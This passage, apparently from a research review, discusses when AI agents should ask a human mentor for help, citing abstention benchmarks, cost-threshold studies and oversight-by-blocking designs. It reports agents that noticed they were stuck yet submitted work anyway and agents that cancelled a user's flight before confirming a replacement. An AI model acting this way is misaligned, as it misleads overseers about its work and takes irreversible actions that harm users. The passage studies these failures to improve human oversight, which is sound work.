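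The models failed in different ways. The GPT models usually acted confidently on false beliefs and rarely asked for help. Claude was more likely to recognise that it was stuck, but in 45% of one class of failures it said so in its reasoning and submitted its work anyway. Better detection of uncertainty would help the GPT models more than Claude, which often did not act on the uncertainty it detected.

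Asking everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude ask questions but not inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. It had to look at the data before it could tell what was missing. This is a good reason to let an agent read before it is allowed to change anything.

An agent that can both read and change things may make changes before it has read what it needs to. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or a new risk. A model scores only when it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The best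 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Models' skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to their skill at recognising when to stop.

Some agents recognised the problem only after taking an irreversible action. Liu and colleagues describe a request to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Agents cancelled the flight first, then found no suitable seat was available and told the user, who now had no flight.

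Whether an agent should ask for help also depends on how much asking costs compared with a mistake. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a human review, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If it acts when it is only 60% sure, it saves one review but has an expected loss equal to four. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models have very different built-in thresholds for acting, and that model size did not predict them. The thresholds of GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini differed by 38 percentage points. Models made close to the best possible decisions when they were told the costs and given more time to think, and further training improved their decisions again. These tests used simple yes-or-no predictions with known costs.

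A correct threshold doesn't help if the agent's confidence is wrong. If it reports 95% confidence on tasks where it is right 70% of the time, it will act without asking and lose the equivalent of three reviews on average. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a weaker model that keeps estimating its own chance of success and hands over to a stronger model when doing so looks better. The method failed in simulations when the estimates were badly calibrated, and it is not yet known whether current models' confidence signals are accurate enough.

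Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by giving it 0.3 points for each useful question, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a bonus for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped it with programming tasks, and the reverse was true, so it had learned something more general than a list of topics to ask about. However, another language model played the person and always answered immediately, while real mentors may be busy or wrong.

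### Mentors who are slow, tired or mistaken

Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step is practically certain to cause one over a million steps, and so is an agent that matches the mentor perfectly.

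A mentor's occasional mistake can cause lasting harm if the agent assumes that whatever the mentor does is safe. If a tired pilot once starts a flip too low and survives, Kosoy's agent will discard every hypothesis in which the pilot never does that. It may then start flips at that height whenever they seem to earn more reward. The proof rules this out by assuming that the mentor never takes a dangerous action. In practice, designers could require several examples before the agent relies on an action, though it would then ask for help more often.

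A mentor may also fail to recognise a danger. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking to Mentee's method when people can spot risky actions as they arise, because blocking interferes less with a successful agent. But in complex environments, a person may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed it. An engineer who would never write a 300-line script to tidy a database might still approve one that looks reasonable. Asking the mentor "What would you do?" is therefore safer than asking "May I do this?", although the mentor's way of doing the task may be slower.

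The theories of Mentee, Kosoy and Plaut all assume that the mentor responds before anything else happens. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, a person took 0.8 seconds to judge a frame, long enough for a helicopter to carry out eight commands. If the pilot is in another room and needs 30 seconds to respond, the agent has to ask before it starts the flip, while it can still hover safely for 30 seconds.

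A software agent can often wait more easily. Saunders and colleagues suggest blocking any action that might lead to a new situation and sending it to a person to judge later. The agent can work on something else in the meantime, but it has to stop at a point where waiting is harmless. For example, an agent that asks before cancelling a flight can wait hours for an answer, but if it asks afterwards, the remaining seats may sell out before anyone replies.
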